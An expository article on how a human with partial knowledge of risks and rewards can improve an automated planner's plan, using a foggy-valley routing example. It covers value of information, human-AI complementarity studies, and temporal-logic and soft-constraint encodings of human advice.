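# How Much a Human with Partial Knowledge of Risks and Rewards Can Improve an Agent's Plan

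## Plans, planning models and how improvement is measured

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions in advance. Examples include deciding which truck carries which parcel, in what order a rover visits its sites, and how a software agent breaks a job into steps. The system that makes the choice, called the planner, may be a classical search program or an agent built on a language model. Either kind compares plans using a representation of the world, which covers the situations that can arise, the effects of each action, and the chances and payoffs of the outcomes. In a language-model agent most of this is implicit, but it can still be wrong. The people who write or train these representations leave things out, some on purpose and some by oversight. Someone working with the planner may know one of the missing things but not nearly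 enough to work out the best plan. How much can that partial knowledge improve the plan, and when does it make the plan worse?

*Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) gives an example from aerial surveillance. A planner routes drones over a grid so that they photograph every target. The operator learns from an intelligence report that two cells of the grid are in heavy fog, where a photograph will probably fail. The operator cannot simply tell the planner to avoid fog, because the planner has no term for it. The operator also doesn't know the probability of failure and could not search the very large number of ways to divide the targets among the drones, a task the planner does well.

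### Decision processes and expected return

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a, s′), the payoff of that step, or its cost if the number is negative;
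- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a payoff once for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if a vehicle met fog a minute ago and the fog is probably still there, a state that records the vehicle's position but not the weather doesn't meet the requirement.

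A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. A list of actions, which is what most people mean by a plan, is enough when nothing random happens. If chance plays a part, the planner needs a policy because it cannot know in advance which states will occur. The word "plan" can refer to either.

Following a plan produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

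G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because of chance, the same plan can bring a different return each time. Its expected return is the average over all the ways it could turn out, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[G], when the actions follow π.

In a task that ends after a limited number of steps γ can equal 1, and the return is then simply the total payoff.

### The planning model and the true model

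The planner judges a plan π by its expected return Ĵ(π) under the planning model, which is the set of states, probabilities and payoffs the planner works with. The plan's true expected return, J(π), depends on the probabilities and payoffs that determine how it turns out in the world, which make up the true model. The planner looks for the plan with the highest Ĵ, but the return the planner's owner can expect from that plan is J.

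Singh and colleagues formalise the problem as a pair of MDPs, one in which the planner computes its policy and one in which the policy earns its rewards. They assume that every state and action in the planner's MDP also exists in the other. Some overlap of this kind is necessary, because no advice could help a planner whose model had nothing in common with the world.

A plan can be optimal in one model and dangerous in the other. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that carries objects from a 3D printer to a human worker. A freshly printed object is hot, so the robot should apply coolant before delivering it. But the robot's model has no term for temperature, and the coolant's only effect in it is to make the object wet. Applying coolant therefore looks like wasted effort, and the best plan in that model is to deliver the object at once,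 while it is still hot.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a planner cannot measure the temperature but has a model that includes it, so it can weigh the possibilities and act cautiously. A planner whose model leaves out temperature treats hot and cold objects as the same situation. Sharma and colleagues also point out that, in their setting, when a feature is missing, the conditions that mention it disappear too, so the incomplete model permits more plans than the world does and makes the task look easier than it is. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) gives a similar example from navigation, where a planner whose model contains no icy states may take very poor paths or never reach the goal.

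### Two routes and a foggy valley

In a small example, a planner sends out a delivery vehicle once a day by one of two routes. The short route runs through a valley and gives a reward of 90 if the valley is clear and 0 if there is fog. The long route always gives 70. Fog fills the valley on 40% of days, but the planner has to choose before anyone has checked the valley, and its planning model doesn't include fog.

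| Route | Expected return in the planning model | Expected return in the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54 |
| Long | 70 | 70 |

The planner takes the short route every day and earns 54 on average, 16 less than it would earn on the long route. A faster computer would not help, since the planner has already found the best plan according to its model. If someone lowered the short route's payoff in the planning model from 90 to 54, the planner would choose the long route, even if the model still did not include fog.

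A wrong model does not always produce a wrong choice. Write e(π) = J(π) − Ĵ(π) for the model's error on a plan. Then

J(short) − J(long) = [Ĵ(short) − Ĵ(long)] + [e(short) − e(long)] = 20 + (−36 − 0) = −16.

The planner picks the wrong route only if the difference between the model's two errors is larger than the margin by which it prefers that route. If bad weather reduced the return of both routes by 36 on average, the model would overstate both returns, but the short route would still be better. If fog came on only 10% of days, the short route would earn 81 and still be the right choice, despite the model's error. In both cases, a person who accurately reported the fog would not improve the return.

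Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive the general form of this identity and test how well a learned model ranks policies. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a runner and a walker, and compared the learned model's ranking with the ranking by actual results in the simulator. Agreement was 0.96 for the runner and 0.80 for the walker, where 1 means identical rankings.

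That is reassuring about the list as a whole, but less so about the top, where a planner picks. Choosing the highest estimate favours plans that the model overrates, and a longer list offers more of them. When Ariq and Ahmad enlarged the pool of candidates from 8 to 32, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best candidate rose from 0.047 to 0.083 (on a normalised scale) for the walker, though it fell for the runner, where it was already tiny. More planning in a faulty model can also lower actual returns. When they took ten policies per task and optimised them further inside the fixed model, actual returns dropped by an average of 22 points for the runner, from a starting range of 40 to 116, and 29 points for the walker, from a starting range of 24 to 171.

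Even a careful modeller cannot ensure that the remaining errors are harmless if the planner can choose any policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair of models exploitable if some policy does better than another in one model and worse in the other. It proves that if policies may change from one time step to the next, such a reversal always exists, unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. There can be no reversal when the planner chooses from only a few plans, as with the two routes when fog is rare. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether it involves the plan the planner would pick. It is therefore a reason to expect that a person will sometimes have something to correct, but how much the correction is worth depends on the task.

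### Gain and the share of the gap closed

Three numbers are enough to measure how much human input improves a plan. Let B be the expected return of the baseline plan, which the planner makes without human input. Let H be the expected return of the plan it makes with that input, and M the highest expected return any plan could reach. All three are calculated under the true model.

gain = H − B

share of the gap closed = (H − B) / (M − B)

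Suppose someone tells the planner enough about the valley to make it switch to the long route. Then B = 54 and H = M = 70, so the gain is 16 and the share is 100%.

Many studies instead report a percentage over the baseline, here 16/54, or about 30%. This figure depends on where the scale's zero is. If a customer pays a flat fee of 100 a day whichever route the vehicle takes, the returns become 154 and 170, and the improvement falls to 10%. Subtracting fixed costs of 50 a day from the original payoffs gives returns of 4 and 20, an improvement of 400%. The advice and the choice of route are the same in all three cases. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) makes this objection to performance ratios in general, noting that a change that looks large on a scale from 0 to 1 almost vanishes on a scale from 1000 to 1001.

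Sutton and Barto set a related exercise about tasks that never end. Adding a constant c to every reward in such a task raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), so comparisons between policies stay the same. In a task that ends, adding a constant at each step can change those comparisons, because a longer route collects more of it. The flat daily fee avoids this problem. Raising all values equally changes neither the gain nor the share. Changing units, say from dollars to cents, changes the gain but not the share.

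Percentage gains also don't show how much improvement was possible. In the drone study, people's advice raised expected return by 10.8% in a task with two drones low on fuel and by 6.7% in a task with one drone out of service. In the low-fuel task, the baseline plan scored 53 out of a possible 70, and the advice raised the average to 58.7, which closed a third of the gap. In the out-of-service task, the baseline plan scored 63 out of a possible 68, so even the best advice could have added no more than 8%. The advice raised the average to 67.3, which closed 86% of the gap.

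Other papers use the same ratio under different names. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and reported the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its agents so that random behaviour counts as 0 and an optimal policy as 1. The ratio can also be negative, which for an agent's plan means that human input made the outcome worse.

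The share is undefined if the baseline plan is already the best, and if the gap is very small, a trivial change in return can move it from 0 to 1. Averages over several tasks can be distorted in the same way whenever the divisor varies. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare et al., 2012) reports that one learning method looked far better across a set of Atari games when scores were averaged relative to a baseline, but that the whole effect came from a single game, Zaxxon. The share also counts every point of the gap equally, although the last few may be much the hardest to gain.

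M also depends on what information the best plan is allowed to use. In the route example, 70 is the ceiling for a planner that must choose without knowing the weather. A weather report every morning would raise that ceiling by what decision theorists call the value of information, and the same advice would then close a smaller share of the gap. In an experiment, M also depends on the "true" model, which the researchers write themselves. Singh and colleagues scored plans in a second model of their own, which treated any danger without a stated probability as 50% likely. A different probability would have given different gains. If a study reports B, H and M and explains where they come from, readers can work out whichever measure they prefer.

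### What a person may know

Partial knowledge is true information about risks or rewards that does not suffice to compute the best plan. There are many places for it to fit, since a planner may have an incomplete account of the goal, the starting situation, the effects of actions or its human teammate's preferences, as *Plan or not* (2014), a paper on human-robot search and rescue, sets out. Five kinds of knowledge cover most cases:

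- A fact absent from the model, such as the fog, or a no-fly zone that the planner has no term for. A weaker version is knowing where the model is thin: Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, observe that experts who cannot complete a model can often mark the parts that may be incomplete.
- A danger without a probability. "The valley gets fog" is true and relevant, and it gives the planner no number to multiply by.
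- An order among goals, for instance that identifying one vessel matters more than identifying another, with no statement of how much more.
- Part of the payoffs. An operator may be sure that one area deserves a much higher reward than the planning model assigns to it and have no view on the rest.
- A good strategy but no new fact. An experienced dispatcher may say "let one drone take all the photographs" purely from a sense of how such jobs go.

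Unlike the other kinds, a strategy can help even when the planning model is correct. Large tasks allow far more plans than a program can examine, so the baseline plan may be worse than the best plan in the planner's own model. A hint about where to look can then raise the return without correcting the model. The hint does not help a planner that has already found the best plan in a correct model.

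## How much a person's information can be worth

In decision theory, the value of information about risks or rewards is the expected return from choosing with that information minus the expected return from choosing without it. This value can be calculated before anyone acts on the information. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) set out the theory. Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984) reprints Howard's paper.

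Howard was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. Howard points out that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. A decision-maker needs a measure that also accounts for the consequences.

### Definition and proof

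Let θ stand for the unknown fact (in the route example, whether the valley is foggy today), and let u(d, θ) be the return from plan d when θ is the case. A planner that must choose without a signal can expect at best

v(∅) = max over d of E[u(d, θ)].

Now let a signal X arrive before the choice, such as a phone call from someone near the valley. The planner revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the plan that is best under the revised ones. Averaged over all the signals that might come, its expected return is

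v(X) = E[ max over d of E[u(d, θ) | X] ].

The value of the information is v(X) − v(∅). A planner who sees the signal can pick a different plan for each value of the signal, while one who doesn't see it averages over the possibilities and picks one plan for all of them.

This value is never negative if the planner uses the signal as well as possible. Let d₀ be the best plan without the signal. Then for every signal x

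max over d of E[u(d, θ) | x] ≥ E[u(d₀, θ) | x],

because d₀ is one of the plans the planner can still choose. Averaging both sides over x turns the left side into v(X). The right side becomes E[u(d₀, θ)], which is v(∅), since the revised expectations average out to the original one. So v(X) ≥ v(∅). The two are equal only if d₀ is still a best plan after every signal that can occur. True and surprising information is worth nothing if it cannot change the choice.

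The argument holds for plans with any number of steps, because a planner that receives the signal can ignore it and follow any policy it could have followed before.

Perfect information, meaning knowledge of θ itself, sets the upper limit, v(θ) = E[max over d of u(d, θ)]. No signal can be worth more, because choosing the best plan for each θ does at least as well as choosing one plan for all the values of θ that a signal leaves possible. Howard calls the ideal source a clairvoyant and concludes that nobody should pay more for an experiment or an expert than a clairvoyant's answer to the same question would be worth.

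### A daily report from the valley

In the route example, the short route returns 90 on a clear day and 0 in fog. When the planner learns that fog fills the valley on 40% of days, it switches from the short route to the long one, and its average return rises from 54 to 70.

Knowing each day's weather would be worth more. Suppose an observer near the valley phones every morning to report the weather and is right 80% of the time on both foggy and clear days.

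| Observer's call | Days with this call and a clear valley | Days with this call and fog | Short route after this call | Long route after this call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 48% | 8% | 77.1 | 70 |
| "Fog" | 12% | 32% | 24.5 | 70 |

The planner takes the short route after a "clear" call, which comes on 56% of days, and the long route otherwise. It earns 0.56 × 77.1 + 0.44 × 70 = 74 on average. With an observer who is always right, it would earn 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82, the most it could earn with any information about the weather.

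Correcting the model accounts for 16 points of the 28-point gain from 54 to 82, and knowing the day's weather accounts for the other 12. The theorem covers only those 12 points, because it assumes that the planner's probabilities are right. A planner that gives fog no chance would value any weather report at zero. It would also disregard an observer who is sometimes wrong, since Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero whatever the evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a similar case, in which a prior puts all its weight on two extreme values and no amount of sampling can shift any to the values in between. In such cases somebody has to change the model before reports can help.

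Raiffa and Schlaifer also give a second way to calculate the 12. They define the opportunity loss of a choice as how much worse it does than the best choice given the facts. The long route loses 20 on a clear day and nothing on a foggy one, which averages 0.6 × 20 = 12. The expected opportunity loss of the best uninformed plan always equals the value of perfect information, and an imperfect signal removes part of it. The 80% observer removes 4 and leaves 8, of which 2.4 comes from clear days that she reports as foggy and 5.6 from foggy days that she reports as clear. Her missed fogs are rarer than her false alarms but lose more than twice as many points in total, so efforts to improve her reports should start with the missed fogs.

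Following an observer's calls improves the plan only if she is right more than 70% of the time. If she is right with probability q, following her calls earns 42 + 40q, which at q = 0.7 equals the 70 the planner can earn without her. If she is right 65% of the time, a call of "clear" raises the chance of a clear valley from 60% to 74%. But the short route is then worth only 66, so the planner should stay on the long route, and her call is worth nothing.

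A planner that overrated her would earn less than one that ignored her. If it believed she was right 80% of the time when the true figure was 60%, it would follow her calls and earn 66 instead of 70. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only a chooser who knows how reliable a signal is and acts accordingly. People often fail to do that, and a planner can too.

### Which of two people is better informed

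With these payoffs, the 80% observer is worth more than the 65% one. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is worth at least as much as another, whatever the payoffs. This comparison goes back to his *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) took a result that others had proved for signals with finitely many outcomes and extended it to signals of any kind.

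QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains when one signal is at least as informative as another, meaning that everyone who reasons by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with it in any decision. This is true exactly when the other signal can be produced from it by adding randomness. For example, reversing one in five of a perfect observer's calls at random produces the calls of an observer who is right 80% of the time. Reversing a quarter of those calls at random produces the calls of a 65% observer. The 65% observer's calls are never more useful than the 80% observer's, because anyone who has the better calls can produce the noisier ones by reversing some at random.

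Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose Anna never misses fog but also reports it on a third of clear days, while Ben never reports fog on a clear day but misses it on a third of foggy days. If the long route yields 70 points, Anna's reports are worth 8 points and Ben's are worth 2.7. If it yields only 40, the uninformed planner does best on the short route, and Anna's reports are worth 6 points and Ben's are worth 10.7. So it may be impossible to say which of two people is better informed without knowing the payoffs.

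### An agent that can look for itself

Suppose the agent can now send a small drone ahead to check the valley. The drone always shows whether there is fog, but using it lowers the reward by 5. An agent that knows the 40% figure will send the drone every day, because 82 − 5 = 77 is more than the 70 from the long route.

A free and perfect report now adds only 5, raising the return from 77 to 82, because it saves only the cost of the drone flight. Before, it added 12. The 80% observer now adds nothing. After a "clear" call, there is a one in seven chance of fog, in which case looking first would save 70, so looking is worth 10 on average. After a "fog" call, there is a three in eleven chance that the valley is clear, in which case looking would gain 20, so it is worth about 5.5 on average. Both figures exceed the flight's cost of 5, so the agent looks whatever the observer tells it.

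Her value returns as looking becomes more expensive:

| Cost of looking | Agent alone | With the 80% observer | With a perfect report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 77 | 82 |
| 8 | 74 | 75.1 | 82 |
| 12 or more | 70 | 74 | 82 |

If looking deducts 8 points, the agent still looks after a "clear" call but takes the long route straight away after a "fog" call, so the observer saves it some flights. If looking deducts 12 or more, it is no longer worthwhile, and the observer's information is worth the full 4 points again.

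The 40% fog rate, by contrast, is worth more to an agent that can look first. If its model leaves out fog, this agent never sends the drone, because it expects the flight to lower its return by 5 and reveal nothing useful. Telling it about the fog raises its return from 54 to 77, a gain of 23, compared with 16 for an agent that cannot look. The person doesn't need to know the exact rate, because looking first is the best plan for any fog rate between about 7% and 75%.

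A person's information is worth what it adds to what the agent already knows or can find out. As an agent gets easier and better ways to check things, it gains less from a person who reports what it could have checked, but someone who can tell it what is worth checking may become more valuable.

### Complements and substitutes

Write A for the information the agent has and H for the information the person has. The marginal value of the person's information is

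v(A, H) − v(A).

A and H are substitutes if this is smaller than v(H) − v(∅), the value of H to an agent with no other information, and complements if it is larger.

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the first is worth 4 points and the second adds only 2.6, so they are substitutes. If the second observer just repeats what the first told her, she adds nothing.

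Weak signals, by contrast, can be worth more together than separately. An observer who is right 65% of the time is worth nothing alone, as shown above. But when two such observers independently call "clear", the chance of a clear valley rises to 84%, the short route is worth about 75, and the planner should take it. Together, the two observers are worth 1.6 points. A person's hunch that would not justify a change of plan by itself can therefore justify one when the agent already has some evidence for the same conclusion.

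In the most extreme case, two pieces of information are worthless separately and perfect together. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two random bits, where what matters is whether they differ. In the valley, the bits could be the color of a lamp, red or green, and a code that changes at random every day and determines which color means fog. An agent with a camera can see the lamp but doesn't know the code, while a dispatcher has the code but can't see the lamp. Neither can improve on the long route alone, but together they can earn the full 82.

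Howard works through a less artificial case. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, and all values are equally likely. The best bid is 5/4, which brings an expected profit of 27/96. He then calculates what a clairvoyant could add:

| What the company learns | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
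|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half its cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just below that bid, if it is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just below the rival bid, if it is above the company's cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The range of possible values for the rival's bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether it gets the contract. Knowing its own cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

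The two facts are also complements, since they are worth 29/96 together but 1/96 and 27/96 separately. Learning its own cost is worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival bid, twice as much as to a company that knows neither fact, so it is hard to say how much of the 29/96 each fact contributes. Guo and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a signal's marginal value over every order in which the signals could arrive. In Howard's example, it would assign 1.5/96 to the cost and 27.5/96 to the rival bid.

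### Measuring what people add to a machine's predictions

The route example gives all the probabilities, but in practice nobody can write down everything a radiologist or a dispatcher knows. Guo and colleagues therefore treat people's decisions as the signal, because any information a person uses should eventually show up in how their decisions vary from case to case. The value people add to a machine's predictions is then v(machine's predictions, human decisions) − v(machine's predictions).

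Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. The procedure needs past cases, each with the machine's prediction, the person's decision and the actual outcome.

1. Train a statistical model to estimate the probability of each outcome from the machine's prediction and the person's decision together.
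2. Train a second model to do so from the machine's prediction alone.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model's probabilities.
4. Score both actions against the actual outcome and average the difference.

The result is an estimate of how much an ideal user could gain from the human decisions, which may be far more than anyone gains in practice. It also differs from accuracy. An observer who was wrong about the fog every day would score as perfectly informative, because an ideal user would learn to reverse her judgments.

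The estimate's accuracy depends on the trained models. Guo and colleagues prove that its error is at most twice the range of the payoffs times the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In practice, the choice of model can change the estimate considerably. Using three different learning methods, the researchers estimated the value of the information in a set of chest X-rays at 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

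Their main demonstration with human judgements uses an earlier experiment on deepfakes, which are videos manipulated with AI. In it, 5,524 people watched videos and stated how likely each was to be fake. They then saw the prediction of a computer vision model with an accuracy of about 65% and could change their answer. Guo and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, so answering 50% every time earns 0.75. They counted the people's answers, the model's predictions and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face, as all the available information, and set its value at 100%. On that scale, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the value and the people's first answers about 15%. The answers people gave after seeing the prediction contained about 30%, so people left much of the information in the predictions unused.

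The 15% doesn't show how much people could add to the model. They would add nothing if they had noticed only what the model had already picked up, but they could add more than 15% if their answers and the model's predictions were complements. They could add at most 35%, since the model's predictions already account for the other 65%. There is some evidence that people and the model picked up different information. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the people's answers more than the model's predictions, while knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have improved the model's predictions more.

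In a second demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models, judging both against blood tests for heart problems. Every model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added some value to every model. The analysis probably understates how much the radiologists' knowledge could add, because it reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". The researchers also ran Blackwell's comparison on the models by checking a grid of payoff functions that weigh missed illness and false alarms differently. A vision transformer did best on all of them, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

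Guo and colleagues also tested whether a higher marginal value leads to better decisions. They asked 421 people to guess house prices from six features, two of which were relabelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that nobody could interpret them. Each person then revised their guesses with help from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but only one used the disguised features. The researchers estimated that this model could add 4.6 percentage points of accuracy to the information already in people's guesses, and that the other could add 2.0.

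People who saw the more informative model reduced their error by 6.2 points, and those who saw the other reduced theirs by 6.0, a difference well within chance. (Both reductions exceed the estimates because the estimates start from an ideal use of people's first guesses, which has less error than the guesses themselves.) The difference was clear only when the screen also highlighted the features on which the model's predictions could add information. The reductions were then 6.9 and 5.3 points. The more informative model's predictions contained the additional information with or without the highlighting, but people benefited from it only when they were shown where it was.

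## Turning a person's knowledge into constraints and preferences

Someone who knows about the fog still has to get that knowledge into the plan. The simplest way is to give the planner a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as "never enter the valley". A hard constraint only removes plans from consideration, so it is not obvious why one should ever help.

By the planner's own estimate, it can't help. For any hard constraint c,

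max { Ĵ(π) : π meets c } ≤ max { Ĵ(π) : π is any plan },

since every plan on the left also appears on the right. If the planning model is correct, Ĵ is the same as J, and if the planner has also searched all the plans, its baseline plan already reaches the maximum on the right. The gain from the constraint is then zero or negative.

A hard constraint can therefore raise the return only if the planning model is wrong or the search was incomplete. The model is wrong about the valley, so the order to stay out raises the true return from 54 to 70, even though it lowers the planner's estimate from 90 to 70.

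Planners often cannot search larger tasks completely. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, gave planners 30 minutes each on six benchmark problems about aircraft carrying passengers and satellites making observations. For the four that involved numerical quantities or overlapping actions, even a week of computation was not enough to find the true optimum. In problems like these, a rule such as "planes should visit each city at most once" can help the planner avoid poor plans.

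### Changing the objective but not the model

Singh and colleagues write the drone operator's problem as (Π, Π′, I, O), where Π is the planning model, Π′ the true model, I the starting state and O the objective. The operator, who knows part of both models, replaces I and O with I′ and O′. The planner then finds a policy for O′ in Π, but the policy's quality depends on how well it achieves the original O in Π′. In the fog task, for example, O′ could be O plus the condition that no drone takes a photograph in the foggy cells. The operator cannot change the transitions, which are the effects of actions and their probabilities.

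Singh and colleagues favor this rule because it lets an operator use any planner that accepts objectives, without knowing how the planner works. They also expect that few operators would have the training to rewrite action definitions, and that operators under time pressure would make mistakes doing so.

This approach limits people to concepts that the model already contains. "Avoid fog" has to become a list of cells, and somebody has to update the list when the fog moves. Other advice can't be expressed in the existing model. Kim and colleagues encoded 53 strategies from their participants, but 15 of these required new variables. For instance, one participant wanted fewer than five calibrations in total, and the satellite model did not count calibrations.

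A constraint also leaves the planner without the reason for it. The agent in the earlier example can send a drone ahead to check the valley, which reduces its reward by 5. Given that fog comes on 40% of days, the agent checks every morning and averages a reward of 77. If it has only the rule never to enter the valley, it has no reason to check and its reward is 70.

### Rules about a whole sequence of states

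A better rule would be "stay out of the valley until the drone has reported it clear". This rule depends on the order of events, so expressing it requires a language for conditions on a whole sequence of states. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL combines statements about a single state, such as "the vehicle is in the valley", using "not", "and", "or" and a few operators for time.

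| Operator | Condition on the sequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □φ (always) | φ holds in every state | □¬valley: the vehicle never enters the valley |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds in at least one state | ◇photo: the drone takes the photograph at some point |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that | ¬valley U clear: a "clear" report comes, and the vehicle stays out until then |
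| ○φ (next) | φ holds in the next state | ○base: the drone is at its base one step from now |

"Until" and "next" are enough to define the others. ◇φ is short for "true until φ", and □φ means that "not φ" never happens.

The "until" rule can recover the missing 7 points. The planning model needs a variable for the drone's report, but it can still leave out fog, in which case the planner predicts that every report will be "clear". It estimates a reward of 85 for sending the drone and taking the short route, and 70 for the long route, so it sends the drone. The vehicle gets 85 on clear days, but on foggy days no "clear" report comes, so it has to take the long route and gets 65. The average is 77, the same as for the agent whose model includes how often fog occurs.

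Strictly, ¬valley U clear requires a "clear" report to arrive eventually, which no plan can ensure on a foggy day. The dispatcher means (¬valley U clear) ∨ □¬valley, which requires the vehicle either to wait for the report before entering the valley or never to enter it.

To enforce such a formula, a program converts it into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the states of a plan one by one and keeps track of how the rule stands. The dispatcher's rule needs three automaton states:

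- Waiting: no "clear" report has come, and the vehicle has stayed out of the valley.
- Released: a "clear" report has come, so the vehicle may go anywhere.
- Broken: the vehicle entered the valley before any "clear" report.

The automaton starts in "waiting" and never leaves either of the other two states once it reaches one. A plan obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "waiting" or "released". Under the strict formula, it must end in "released". *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that every LTL formula about finite sequences can be converted into an automaton in this way. For tasks that go on forever, planners use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

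The planner then searches the product of the model and the automaton. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) defines each state of the product as a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. An action leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if it leads from s to s′ in the model and the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading s′. In an MDP, the probabilities and rewards carry over from the model. An ordinary planning algorithm can then find a plan, as long as it avoids every pair in which q is "broken".

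The pairs are necessary because the Markov property requires the current state to contain everything that matters for the next choice. The automaton's state records whether a "clear" report came earlier, which the vehicle's position does not show. The drawback is that this rule can triple the number of states, and ten separate rules with three automaton states each can multiply it by up to 59,049.

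When actions have random effects, a policy must obey a hard constraint in every sequence of events it could produce. If wind might blow a drone into a forbidden cell whatever the drone does, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

### Preferences and penalties

Kim and colleagues avoided hard constraints because a participant's bad or infeasible strategy could have left the planner with no valid plan. They instead used soft constraints, which a plan may break at a stated penalty. The planner cannot discard plans that break soft constraints, so the search often takes longer. In the drone study, average planning time rose from 0.6 to 55 seconds.

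The standard way to write soft constraints comes from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning competitions use to describe their tasks. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended it with conditions on whole plans, such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "within" a deadline. A user can make any of these conditions hard or label it a preference. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which Kim and colleagues write as

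total cost = Σ c(a) + Σ λ(p),

where the first sum adds up the costs of the plan's actions a, and the second adds up the penalties λ(p) for the preferences p that the plan breaks. If three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1, a plan that breaks those worth 10 and 1 pays 11 in penalties, and one that breaks those worth 5 and 1 pays 6. The second plan is better unless its actions cost at least 5 more.

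PDDL 3.0 treats a preference as either kept or broken, so the wording can change the result. Gerevini and Long give the example of a tour that should take everyone to Paris. If "every tourist visits Paris" is a single preference, the penalty is the same whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If there is a separate preference for each tourist, the penalty grows with each one who misses Paris.

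In the route example, a penalty of λ for entering the valley lowers the planner's estimate of the short route to 90 − λ. The long route is worth 70, so the planner switches to it only if λ is above 20, and any such penalty brings the full gain of 16. A person who knows only that fog is a serious problem can therefore pick 25 or 1,000 with the same result.

The size of the penalty matters more if the payoffs are different. Suppose the long route returns only 50, so the short route, with its true return of 54, is better. A penalty above 40, or a hard constraint, would still make the planner take the long route and lose 4 points. The ideal penalty is 36, the average loss from fog, because it corrects the planner's estimate of the short route to 54. The planner then makes the right choice whatever the long route returns, but calculating that penalty requires knowing both how often fog occurs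 and how many points are lost when it does.

Kim and colleagues set the penalty for ignoring a strategy at 20% of the problem's estimated cost. Values from 1% to 50% produced nearly the same plans, which they suggest is probably because almost all the strategies were helpful. A small penalty is enough when a strategy favors plans that the model already assigns a lower cost, but in the valley the penalty has to outweigh an error in the model.

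People also find penalties hard to set. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which users of planning tools could not tell how a numerical weight would affect the plan or which number to choose. Their system for language-model planners therefore asks users only to mark each condition as hard or soft. A model checker, a program that tests every behaviour a plan allows, verifies the hard conditions, and a language model judges the soft ones. In their studies, the two labels improved users' ratings of the system's usefulness and performance.

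### Editing rewards, shaping and correcting the model

The person can also change the payoffs directly instead of stating a condition. For example, lowering the short route's reward from 90 to 54 has the same result as a penalty of 36. Thirteen of the strategies that Kim and colleagues encoded required changing the objective, such as by adding the number of flights to the cost.

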